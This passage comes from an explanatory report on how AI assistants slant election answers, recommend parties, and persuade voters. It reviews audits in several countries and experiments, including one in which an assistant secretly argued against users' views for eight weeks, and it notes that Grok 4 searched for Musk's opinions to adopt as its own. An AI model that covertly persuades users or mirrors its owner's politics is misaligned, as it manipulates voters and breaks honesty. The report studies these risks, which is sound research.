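Real users rarely announce their party, but an assistant with memory may be able to infer it. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested the effect of memory with 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last four days before the midterms. The same questions were asked from each participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The repeats let the researchers separate the effect of memory from the ordinary variation in ChatGPT's wording. Two AI models from different companies, not told which answers had used memory, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

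With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, or about a tenth of the ordinary spread in ratings. This shift was small, but individual answers could move much further. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation. The slant came mostly from emphasis, and the project found no substantial differences in sources or tone. These results are preliminary.

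Personalisation of this kind is an odd form of developer influence because OpenAI decided that ChatGPT would have a memory, but the user's politics determine the direction of the slant. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans ask, the shifts roughly cancel out in the total vote, though both groups may become surer of what they already thought. The effect on the total would be larger in a place where one party's supporters use assistants much more than the other's.

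A second MIT project, the LLM Election Observatory, followed the 2026 midterms. The team put a fixed set of questions to several AI systems every few days and varied the user's location, party and identity (Abazorius 2026, *Q&A*). The researchers told Hsu in September that it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias, but Adam Berinsky, one of the project's leaders, warned voters not to treat AI as a neutral source. The Algorithms+Elections Project criticizes audits like the Observatory's for not reflecting how people really use chatbots, since most audits query the model directly and miss the consumer product's instructions and memory. Cen and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their 2024 study. But a fixed set of simulated users makes it easier to compare systems over months, which is impossible in a four-day study of real accounts.

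In Kulp (2025), *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, Sarah Cen suggests that assistants should start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape it. Voters would then knowingly supply the criteria, as Mia Taylor did when she asked Claude for progressive groups.

### The limits of control

Even an owner with strong political views and full access to the system prompt cannot get every answer they want. xAI's changes pushed more than half of Grok's answers to the right, but about a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to New York Times results quoted by FlowingData (2025). A short instruction to distrust the media or be politically incorrect doesn't specify a position on abortion, so the model's answer has to come from its training.

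The eight-week experiment had a similar problem. Users assigned to hear arguments for a universal basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy, compared with 1.8 for those assigned to hear arguments against it. The opposing arguments were harder to work into conversations naturally, and they often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. A developer would therefore be wrong to assume that two such instructions were equally strong.

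Some slants arise without anyone asking for them. In July 2025, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when asked for its own. According to xAI, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that as xAI's product it should align itself with the company. If that is right, nobody had told Grok to copy Musk. xAI added a line to the prompt that required independent analysis.

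A developer may not know that its model has a political slant. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and American voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because strongly liberal positions on some issues offset strongly conservative positions on others. A test that reports one average would hide these positions, but a voter who asks only about housing gets the model's slant on housing. The researchers describe whatever consistency the models show as an unintentional byproduct of the training data and later training.

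Some slants are deliberate. Brookings argues that chatbots have historically leaned liberal, "sometimes deliberately so", and that companies now face political pressure to make them more conservative. Users usually can't tell from the answers alone whether a developer chose a slant or never noticed it.

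## Which parties and candidates do assistants recommend?

When researchers make an assistant choose a party for a voter, it usually picks one on the voter's side of politics. But it tends to recommend the same party to many voters on that side, even when another would suit them equally well or better. The evidence comes from audits in which researchers describe invented or anonymous voters to an assistant and count the parties it names.

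### Two Dutch parties

On 21 October 2025, eight days before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to ask chatbots whom to vote for. It had tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat on invented voter profiles, each with views typical of one party's supporters. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report that the authority used 200 profiles for each party in parliament, while Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) puts the total at about 1,500.

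Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that four chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56 percent of cases, either the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and Labour. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80 percent. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30 percent for the PVV and 25 percent for the alliance.

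Fifteen parties sat in parliament, so if each had the same number of profiles, an adviser that matched every profile with its own party would have put these two first about 13 percent of the time. The 56 percent is not an estimate of how often chatbots would recommend them to actual voters, because real voters don't divide equally among the parties and these two had many more supporters than most. It is more telling that the chatbots almost never named the Christian Democrats or the farmers' party BBB, even for profiles that matched those parties exactly.

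Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on each side had "sucked up all the votes in that corner". He thinks this happens because language models predict likely words, so a right-wing profile leads to a party that seems a safe choice for someone on the right. The models can also fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues but not all. News coverage can't fully explain the pattern. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were presumably in the news a lot, since forecasts had them winning the most seats, but the chatbots also named JA21, a young right-wing party with comparatively little coverage, surprisingly often.

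The centrist party D66 was seldom the chatbots' first choice. It then won the election with 16.9 percent of the vote, just ahead of the PVV, according to International IDEA's *Netherlands*. ChatGPT did favour D66, however, when 47 employees of the Dutch radio station BNR asked four chatbots which single party to vote for "if I want the Netherlands to do well". It named D66 in three-quarters of cases, according to IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for*. The employees had given no political views, so ChatGPT had to determine what would be good for the country. The same assistant can therefore favour or neglect a party depending on the kind of question.

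### Japan's Communist Party

*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) reports a larger audit, run in the last week before Japan's lower house election of 8 February 2026. The snap election had a 13-day campaign and 11 parties, some of which published their manifestos only days before the vote, so people had good reason to want a quick way to choose. The researchers asked the models about the ballot on which people choose a party rather than a local candidate, where there was little reason to recommend a tactical vote.

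Each prompt described a man or a woman living in a city or the countryside in one of 11 regions. Nearly all the prompts also gave a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues and called that issue the voter's most important. With 24 possible opinions and one version without any, this made 2 × 2 × 25 = 100 profiles per region, or 1,100 in all. Four models received the full set on seven days and a fifth on five days, for 36,300 queries in total. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one that searched the web and one that also searched X.

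The voter's opinions had by far the largest effect on which party the models recommended. Compared with giving no opinion, supporting a change to the constitution raised the chance of a recommendation for the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) by 50 to 68 percentage points, depending on the model. Opposing the change raised the chance of a recommendation for the Communist Party by 37 to 98 points. Opinions on defence spending, nuclear power and an espionage law had similar effects, while opinions on economic issues led to recommendations for a wider range of parties. Demographic details such as the voter's sex changed the chance of a recommendation by at most 7 points.

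All five models, from three rival companies, converged on the Communists, even though other parties also fitted. Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democratic Party were equally left-leaning on the constitution and nuclear power, and the Centrist Reform Coalition was a larger party left of centre.

The models had only one opinion per voter, which left several parties effectively tied, so the audit mainly shows how the models break ties. A voter who explained four or five opinions might well get a different recommendation. But many users surely care about one issue and ask which party to support, and those on the Japanese left would have tended to get the same answer.

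Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to which sources the models could access. The Communist Party's website, which includes its newspaper, Akahata, is completely open. Major Japanese newspapers have put up technical barriers against AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, mainly because of copyright. Party websites were the main source for 42 percent of GPT-5 Mini's answers, and national newspapers for only 13 percent. The researchers also asked models to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations. The models reliably identified newspapers and broadcasters as news but sometimes put party pages in the same category, and web search didn't consistently help. The mistake is understandable for Akahata, which has a masthead, signed editorials and articles that look like those in other newspapers.

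This explanation is plausible, but the citations alone can't establish it. Both versions of Grok relied mostly on national newspapers, so the barriers evidently did not keep every model out. Yet some of the largest swings toward the Communists came from Grok. Gemini included links in only 0.1 percent of its answers, so it is very hard to tell which sources it used. Miyazaki and Hall accept that the citations don't explain the differences between models, and leave later research to separate the effects of training data, post-training and search.

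The lean toward the Communists disappeared when the voter gave no opinion. In those cases, GPT-4o Mini and the two versions of Grok named the LDP in 41 to 50 percent of answers, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini refused more than half the time. Only GPT-5 Mini named the Communists in more than 2 percent of answers. An audit that used only these prompts would have found, if anything, an advantage for the governing LDP.

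How often GPT-5 Mini refused to recommend a party also depended on the voter's views. It refused in 16 percent of cases with a left-leaning opinion and 21 percent with a right-leaning one, and in 38 percent of cases with the right-leaning opinion on foreign workers. Grok recommended a party in every case.

The five models were mostly cheaper ones, so Miyazaki and Hall repeated the test in March 2026 with the four strongest available at the time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Left-leaning views again pushed the models toward recommending the Communist Party, and the pattern now appeared in a fourth company's model as well.

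Better sources might weaken it. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* relays a suggestion that election commissions publish every party's positions in a comparable, AI-readable form. A German team took a similar approach in 2025 with Wahl.Chat, a chatbot that relies on party manifestos and tells the user when a party has no stated position. But even an assistant with perfect information about the parties would need a rule for turning a voter's opinions into a recommendation, which Hall treats as a separate problem.

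### The matching rule

Atkinson and Saproza use a formula for this in their German audit. It scores how well party *j* agrees with a voter, which political scientists call congruence:

Congruence_j = −Σ w_i · |x_i − z_ij|

Here x_i is the voter's position on issue *i*, z_ij is the party's position, and w_i is how important the issue is to the voter. The sum is a weighted distance much like the Wahl-O-Mat's. Because of the minus sign, a party that agrees with the voter on everything scores 0 and the others score below 0.

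Suppose positions on immigration and tax each run from 1 to 11, with higher numbers meaning stricter immigration rules and lower taxes. A voter is at 9 on immigration, with importance 5, and at 3 on tax, with importance 2. Party P is at 7 on immigration and 3 on tax, and Party Q is at 10 on immigration and 8 on tax.

- P scores −(5 × 2 + 2 × 0) = −10.
- Q scores −(5 × 1 + 2 × 5) = −15.

P is the better match. But if an assistant counts immigration three times as heavily as the voter asked, the issue's importance becomes 15, and Q wins with −25 to P's −30. Any weight more than double what the voter asked for would make Q win. The assistant could truthfully explain that Q is closer on immigration, the issue the voter cares about most, and the voter couldn't see the extra weight.

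A different rule can produce the same result without changing the weights. In the directional theory of voting, people prefer parties that take their side of an issue strongly, even if those parties go further than they would. One version measures every position from the middle of the scale, here 6, and multiplies the voter's position by the party's on each issue. The voter is at +3 on immigration and −3 on tax, P is at +1 and −3, and Q is at +4 and +2. P scores 5 × 3 × 1 + 2 × (−3) × (−3) = 33, and Q scores 5 × 3 × 4 + 2 × (−3) × 2 = 48.

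| Rule | Party P | Party Q | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, with the voter's weights | −10 | −15 | P |
| Distance, with immigration tripled | −30 | −25 | Q |
| Direction, with the voter's weights | 33 | 48 | Q |

Someone who saw only the recommendation for Q could not tell whether the assistant had changed the weights or used another respectable theory of voting.

### Germany's AfD

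Atkinson and Saproza used answers that 6,022 voters gave in a survey after Germany's 2025 federal election. The answers covered the voters' positions on taxes, immigration and climate policy, and how important they considered each issue. The researchers gave these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash in batches of 20, without the voters' age, sex or education, and told it to reply with only the name of one party for each person. They compared its choices with those of an expert model, which applied a formula to party positions from a 2024 survey of political scientists.

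Gemini chose the far-right AfD for 29 percent of respondents. The expert model chose it for about 19 percent, and just under 15 percent of the sample had voted for it. Gemini chose the far-left Die Linke for under 2 percent, compared with 5 percent for the expert model. The two models' choices differed for roughly a third of respondents, but Gemini's choice was generally on the same side of politics as the expert model's. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the expert model had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini chose the centre-left SPD for most of the people whom only the expert model had matched with Die Linke.

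This resembles the Dutch result, where assistants recommended one party to voters who matched its neighbours. But here the assistants steered left-wing voters away from the most radical party and toward a more moderate one, the opposite of what happened in Japan. The audits therefore don't support a general rule that assistants favour the extremes, or that they favour the left.

Gemini's advice would still have brought many people's votes closer to their stated opinions. Just over half would have switched to a party they agreed with more, about 12 percent would have switched to one they agreed with less, and just over a third had already voted for the party Gemini recommended. The average gain was equivalent to finding a party about 1.5 points closer on an issue of the highest importance. People with the least interest in politics gained 43 percent more than those with the most, and people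 with the least formal education gained 32 percent more than those with the most.

These gains depend on defining a good vote as one that scores well on three issues. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that voters have dozens of other reasons for choosing a party. For example, a voter who wants strict immigration rules but regards the AfD as a danger to democracy would count as better off after switching from the CDU/CSU to the AfD. The respondents had also put numbers on their opinions, which hardly anyone does when talking to a chatbot.

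The skew persisted when the researchers ran everything again. Gemini named the same party as before for 85 percent of respondents, and the parties' overall shares barely changed. A voter might get a different answer on a second try, but the AfD would still receive about the same share of recommendations.

Atkinson and Saproza suggest several causes. The AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data than smaller parties do. Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would make the AfD the closest match for more voters. Gemini may also apply its own weights or something like the directional rule. All of these would produce much the same recommendations.

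### Undecided voters in Wales and close races in America

Before the 2026 election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, BBC Wales journalists posed as three fictional voters and asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok whom to vote for. Some of these voters told the chatbots less than the voters in the German and Japanese audits, who at least supplied an opinion. Summer reports in *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* that some of the chatbots refused at first, but with further prompting each of them recommended one or two parties to at least one voter.

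For two of the fictional voters, Siân and David, the chatbots' recommendations mostly matched each other and the political beliefs that researchers had given the characters. The third, Lauren, was a floating voter. Researchers told the chatbots only that she drove a lorry, was single, rented a flat, and worried about the cost of living and the health service. ChatGPT suggested Labour or the Welsh nationalists, Plaid Cymru, while Grok suggested Reform UK, a party of the populist right.

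Three characters are far too few to measure a slant, but Lauren's case is consistent with the BNR test and the Japanese prompts that stated no opinions. When a voter has clear views, they largely determine which side an assistant recommends. When a voter has none, the assistant has to choose on some other basis, and different assistants choose differently. A developer's choices could therefore matter most for voters who tell an assistant least about what they want.

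Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, the largest audit of the 2026 US midterms, found that assistants often disagreed even when voters stated a priority. It put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok every day and had collected 274,931 answers by the start of November. In one example, an undecided Alaskan who wanted to limit oil and gas development asked which candidate's record and positions fitted best. On identical questions over 30 days, at least one of the four assistants named a different candidate 42 percent of the time.

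Some of that disagreement is probably chance. Gemini changed its answer for 15 percent of the German respondents on a second try. This would happen if it were equally likely to name either of two parties for 30 percent of respondents and never changed its answer for the rest. Under the same assumption, four answers from a *single* assistant would not all match in 26 percent of cases (0.30 × 7/8). If American answers vary as much as the German ones did, more than half of the 42 percent could arise without any difference between the companies' assistants.

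Voting Monitor also compared the assistants' choices with the polls. These were the leads in five Senate races:

| Race | Polls | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Peltola (Democrat) +1.2 | Sullivan (Republican) +12 |
| Iowa | Hinson (Republican) +1.0 | Hinson (Republican) +11 |
| Maine | Jackson (Democrat) +0.7 | Collins (Republican) +12 |
| Michigan | El-Sayed (Democrat) +1.8 | El-Sayed (Democrat) +4.6 |
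| Ohio | Brown (Democrat) +4.6 | Brown (Democrat) +23 |

The assistants made all five races look less close than the polls did, but they did not consistently favour one party. In Alaska, Maine and Ohio, they preferred the candidate who had served longer in the Senate. Asking whose record fits best may favour candidates with long records, although three races are little evidence for this.

Polls are also a strange benchmark, because they count voters and Voting Monitor counts assistants' answers to a chosen set of questions. If more of those questions mention priorities that suit Sherrod Brown, he will do better with the assistants than in the polls, even if every answer is sensible. The gaps in the table therefore do not by themselves show that the assistants are slanted.

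An assistant can also hurt a candidate by leaving them out. Several chatbots gave BBC Wales incomplete lists of candidates. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) found that chatbots invented races and misidentified candidates across the United States.

All of these audits measure what assistants recommend when someone insists on an answer. The German prompt allowed only a party name as an answer, and BBC Wales kept asking after a refusal. Recommendations may be much rarer in ordinary use, since the Algorithms+Elections Project got almost none from real ChatGPT accounts. But it tested only ChatGPT, on well-known Senate races in one country, so the rate could be much higher in other elections or with other assistants, especially Grok.

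### Skew without intent

According to International IDEA, the Dutch authority called the bias clear but not deliberate. It attributed the faults to the way chatbots work rather than to any effort by AI companies to promote particular parties.

The convergence in Japan also suggests that the developers did not intend it. OpenAI, Google and xAI compete with one another, and none of them has an obvious reason to promote communism. Their models more likely converged because they learned from much of the same text, read some of the same websites and went through similar training. Voters who switch to a rival's assistant may therefore get the same answer, which weakens one of the usual benefits of competition.

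The direction of the skew also varied by country. One version of Gemini favoured Germany's far right, and an earlier version favoured Japan's Communists. A developer with a single political agenda would be unlikely to favour both. This isn't conclusive, because the versions differ and a company could in principle pursue different aims in different countries. But the results can be explained without anyone having planned them. Hall adds in Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* that AI companies have no interest in advertising their products as political advisers.

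Evidence of intent would have to come from somewhere else, such as internal documents, a leaked system prompt or an employee's testimony. Comparing the same model under two settings, as the New York Times did with Grok's old prompts, can show the effect of a developer's choice but not the reason for it. In a small comparison of this kind in the Japanese audit, letting Grok search X as well as the web lowered the Communists' share of recommendations by 1.0 percentage points and the LDP's by 1.4, and raised Reiwa's by 1.9. Because the model was the same, this is a fairly direct measure of the effect of one retrieval choice. The effect was small and favoured the left, although many people in the United States regard X as right-leaning.

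An accidental skew can still move votes. To measure Google's influence, we would have to compare Gemini with the version Google would have produced if it had chosen differently, but the ten-point gap compares Gemini with the expert model, which is a formula. If every model trained on German text would favour the AfD about as much, Google's particular training choices added little to the skew. However, Google left Gemini able to name a party, when it could have made the model refuse, list the three closest parties or apply a published formula.

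## Can a developer change voters' minds through an assistant?

A developer that tells an assistant to argue for one side can change many people's minds with a single conversation each. The effect is much smaller when the assistant has to work its arguments into conversations about other topics. Most of the experiments behind these findings leave out voters who ask for a recommendation and intend to follow it.

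The research began with search engines. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments in which they put pages favouring one of two candidates first in the search results. This shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more, and many of those voters showed no sign of noticing. Unlike a search engine, which only ranks other people's pages, an assistant writes the answer itself.

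In 2024, two teams tried something similar with chatbots. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants discussed obscure subjects such as covenant marriage. They also played a mayor dividing leftover money among four public services. The liberal and conservative versions usually moved people toward their slant, even people from the opposite party. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the money by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5.

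In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 695 registered voters to discuss Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo or Meta's Llama 3 over five exchanges. They didn't tell the models to argue for either candidate, but all three favoured Biden, and his lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

The change in the lead exaggerates the effect, because the researchers counted anyone even slightly closer to Biden as a Biden voter. A participant who moved from 50 to 51 on a 100-point scale was counted as going from undecided to voting for Biden. Average support for Biden on the scale rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Compared with a control group of 240 people who wrote about politics without AI, the rise was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

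A later experiment casts some doubt on whether an assistant's ordinary slant has any effect. Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss a policy issue with models that were not told to persuade them, and detected no change in the voters' views. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. When they told the same models to argue for one side, views shifted by more than 10 percentage points compared with conversations without that instruction.

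The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Potter and colleagues used older models that clearly favored one of two candidates, while Aldahoul and colleagues tested policy issues. Still, the evidence that an accidental slant changes minds is much weaker than the evidence that a deliberate instruction does.

### One persuasive conversation

Two large studies came out in December 2025. In the first, published in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots campaign for a candidate. For the American experiment, held before the 2024 presidential election, the researchers asked 2,306 citizens how likely they were to vote for Trump or Kamala Harris, then randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued for one of the two (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank,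 reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

The 3.9 points measure movement along the scale, not the percentage of Trump voters who switched to Harris. Someone who goes from 10 to 14 still intends to vote for Trump. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate became only slightly more favourable. The same method produced larger effects before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

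The chatbots were more convincing when they used facts and evidence, for instance about policy, than when they discussed the candidates' personalities. They had instructions to stick to facts, but those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai (2025) call this result uncomfortable in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies. A developer who told the chatbots of two opposing campaigns to stick to facts could still spread more falsehoods for one campaign than for the other.

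The second study appeared in Science. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, wanted to know what makes an AI conversation persuasive. They recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied several things that a developer controls, or could control:

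| Change | Added effect on opinions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025, compared with August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a simple prompt to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts changes of mind (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

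The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change minds. The assistant then wrote at least a dozen possible replies each time, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. With this method, a small open model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Developers and others therefore don't need one of the largest models to build an assistant this persuasive.

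OpenAI had presumably not been trying to make GPT-4o better at political persuasion, but an ordinary update increased the model's persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The same update cut the share of its claims that were accurate by 12.5 percentage points.

The more persuasive settings generally produced less accurate answers. The newer GPT-4o's claims were 78 percent accurate under other prompts but only 62 percent accurate when it was told to concentrate on facts. The researchers estimate that a model tuned for persuasion in every way they tested would shift opinions by 15.9 percentage points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in a typical conversation.

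However, the falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more convincing. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes chatbots as equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie. The model's persuasiveness depended instead on how many checkable claims it made. A developer who wanted to sway voters could therefore rely on a one-sided selection of facts.

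A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36 and 42 percent of the original change in opinion. A conversation in early October could therefore still have some effect on a vote in early November.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that newer models are more persuasive than campaign advertisements. They tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. Conversations with the models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The two are not fully comparable, because the video lasted at most a minute and the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. In the first of the two experiments, the models agreed to argue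 their assigned side in every conversation.

Some details are still in dispute. Chen and colleagues found that the prompt to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive, so it does not work reliably across models. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message. Both teams found little benefit from tailoring the argument to the person, so knowledge of individual users is less likely to be a developer's main advantage.

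### From opinions to actions

A change in someone's stated opinion may not change their vote. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could get people to act, using eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. They recruited 14,779 British adults, some of whom talked to a model that urged them to sign and others to a model that discussed something neutral. To count as signing, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates.

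The persuasive conversations raised the rate of petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations to the organizations behind the petitions.

The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the techniques, including appeals to emotion and help with planning the next step, raised signing by 23.7 points. Across strategies, the effect on opinions did not predict the effect on signing. With only eight strategies, and modest differences in how many signatures they produced, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, the result is a good reason not to estimate votes directly from survey answers.

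The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Political scientists call this second effect mobilization. A developer might therefore be able to influence an election without changing anyone's mind, by getting more of one side's supporters to vote.

Voting is harder than signing a petition, though. Participants could sign immediately after the conversation, but a voter may have to remember the model's arguments for several days, travel to a polling place and then choose in private.

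### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

All these experiments paid people to talk about politics with an AI. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla instead wanted to know what would happen if a company secretly gave its assistant a political aim and people used it as usual. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they built an assistant with the main features of ChatGPT, powered by Claude Sonnet 5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After the month of practice tasks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

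- **Hidden persuasion (1,422 people).** For eight weeks from 5 August 2026, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against the user's own view of a universal basic income.
- **No persuasion (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instruction.
- **One open conversation (632 people).** These people also used the uninstructed assistant for eight weeks. In the final survey, a chatbot then openly argued against their view.

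In the first group, the assistant's instructions let it add a sentence or two for or against basic income when a related subject came up, at most once per conversation. The researchers paid every participant for each week with at least ten conversations.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a yes-or-no version of the question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
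| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Increase in users' sense that the AI was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The attitude scale combined three questions about guaranteeing people an income. The yes-or-no version used only the question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, and counted neutral answers as opposition. The 1-point change has a 95% confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or a few points. The interval for the open conversation is 17 to 25 points.

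Hidden persuasion was ineffective partly because many people never encountered it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, the assistant had not mentioned basic income to four in ten people in the first group. By the end, it had raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of their conversations.

Low exposure explains only some of the gap. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only the people who heard an argument because of it, its effect on them was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 divided by 0.51), which is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Hearing more arguments didn't seem to increase the effect either. The people whose earlier use offered the most openings heard 1.87 arguments on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the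 fewest, but their views didn't change more.

The models could persuade people. In a separate test before the launch, a single conversation about basic income shifted opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. The more likely explanation is that a couple of sentences about basic income, in a conversation about a household budget, persuade much less than several minutes of argument.

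The comparison exaggerates the gap in one respect. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while people in the hidden-persuasion group might have last heard an argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for persuasion in the final 24 hours, the hidden effect was 0.10, although this group was not random. If the effect of the open conversation faded as quickly as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025, it would be about 0.14 after a month, still four times the overall hidden effect. Because the hidden effect was so small, the team cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later, and nobody knows how long the larger effect lasted.

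Users noticed the hidden persuasion to some extent. Those exposed to it rated the assistant as more biased and more intent on persuading them than users in the group without persuasion did. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale. But the two groups trusted the assistant about equally and sent about the same number of messages.

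Velez and colleagues argue that a company would lose customers because of this dissatisfaction. To have more effect, the assistant would need to raise politics more often or argue harder, which would make the attempt easier to detect. They also took users' opening messages from 437 conversations in which the assistant had raised basic income, and generated a new reply to each with an instruction to persuade openly. A model trained to predict people's preferences rated these replies lower than those with hidden persuasion. There seems to be a trade-off between persuading users and satisfying them, but the measured drop in satisfaction was small. Some users may also have thought about bias only because the survey asked them about it.

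### How far the result reassures

The experiment is strong evidence that a company cannot easily change its users' politics by adding an unobtrusive sentence to their everyday conversations with the assistant. The researchers chose an issue on which few people have firm views and paid participants to keep using the assistant. They expect smaller effects on a more polarized issue or in a prominent election.

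Other features of the design made persuasion harder. The researchers changed only the system prompt, whereas a developer could also change the post-training or the sources an assistant retrieves. They deliberately kept the instruction mild. Participants also knew they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive messages.

The biggest limitation in applying this result to elections is that the assistant had to steer conversations to its subject. An assistant designed to favour a candidate doesn't need to do this when a voter asks about the candidates. These conversations are a small share of the total, but a developer who cared about an election could concentrate on them.

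A shorter experiment by the same team, with 4,423 people, is closer to this situation. In July, before the main study, they gave the assistant a hidden instruction either to present social media as good for mental health or to give both sides, then paid participants to discuss social media with it. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was 0.03, no longer distinguishable from zero.

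The instruction was secret in both experiments, so secrecy alone can't explain why the arguments about basic income had so little effect. It seems to matter more whether the conversation is about the subject. The one-sided version was also allowed to steer web searches toward favourable sources, as a real assistant could. The team had not registered this experiment in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main one, but it may better indicate how a slanted assistant could affect someone who asks it about a ballot measure.

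Trust also affects how much people are swayed. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less successful with those who had been led to see it as politically biased. Fisher and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants who noticed a model's slant were swayed about as much as those who didn't. Their evidence on this point is weaker because they could not randomly assign who noticed.

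If perceived bias does make people harder to persuade, voters may be least protected when they choose an assistant because they think it is neutral. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that voters are turning to AI tools as nonpartisan researchers instead of using news coverage and voter guides.

### Voters who ask for a recommendation

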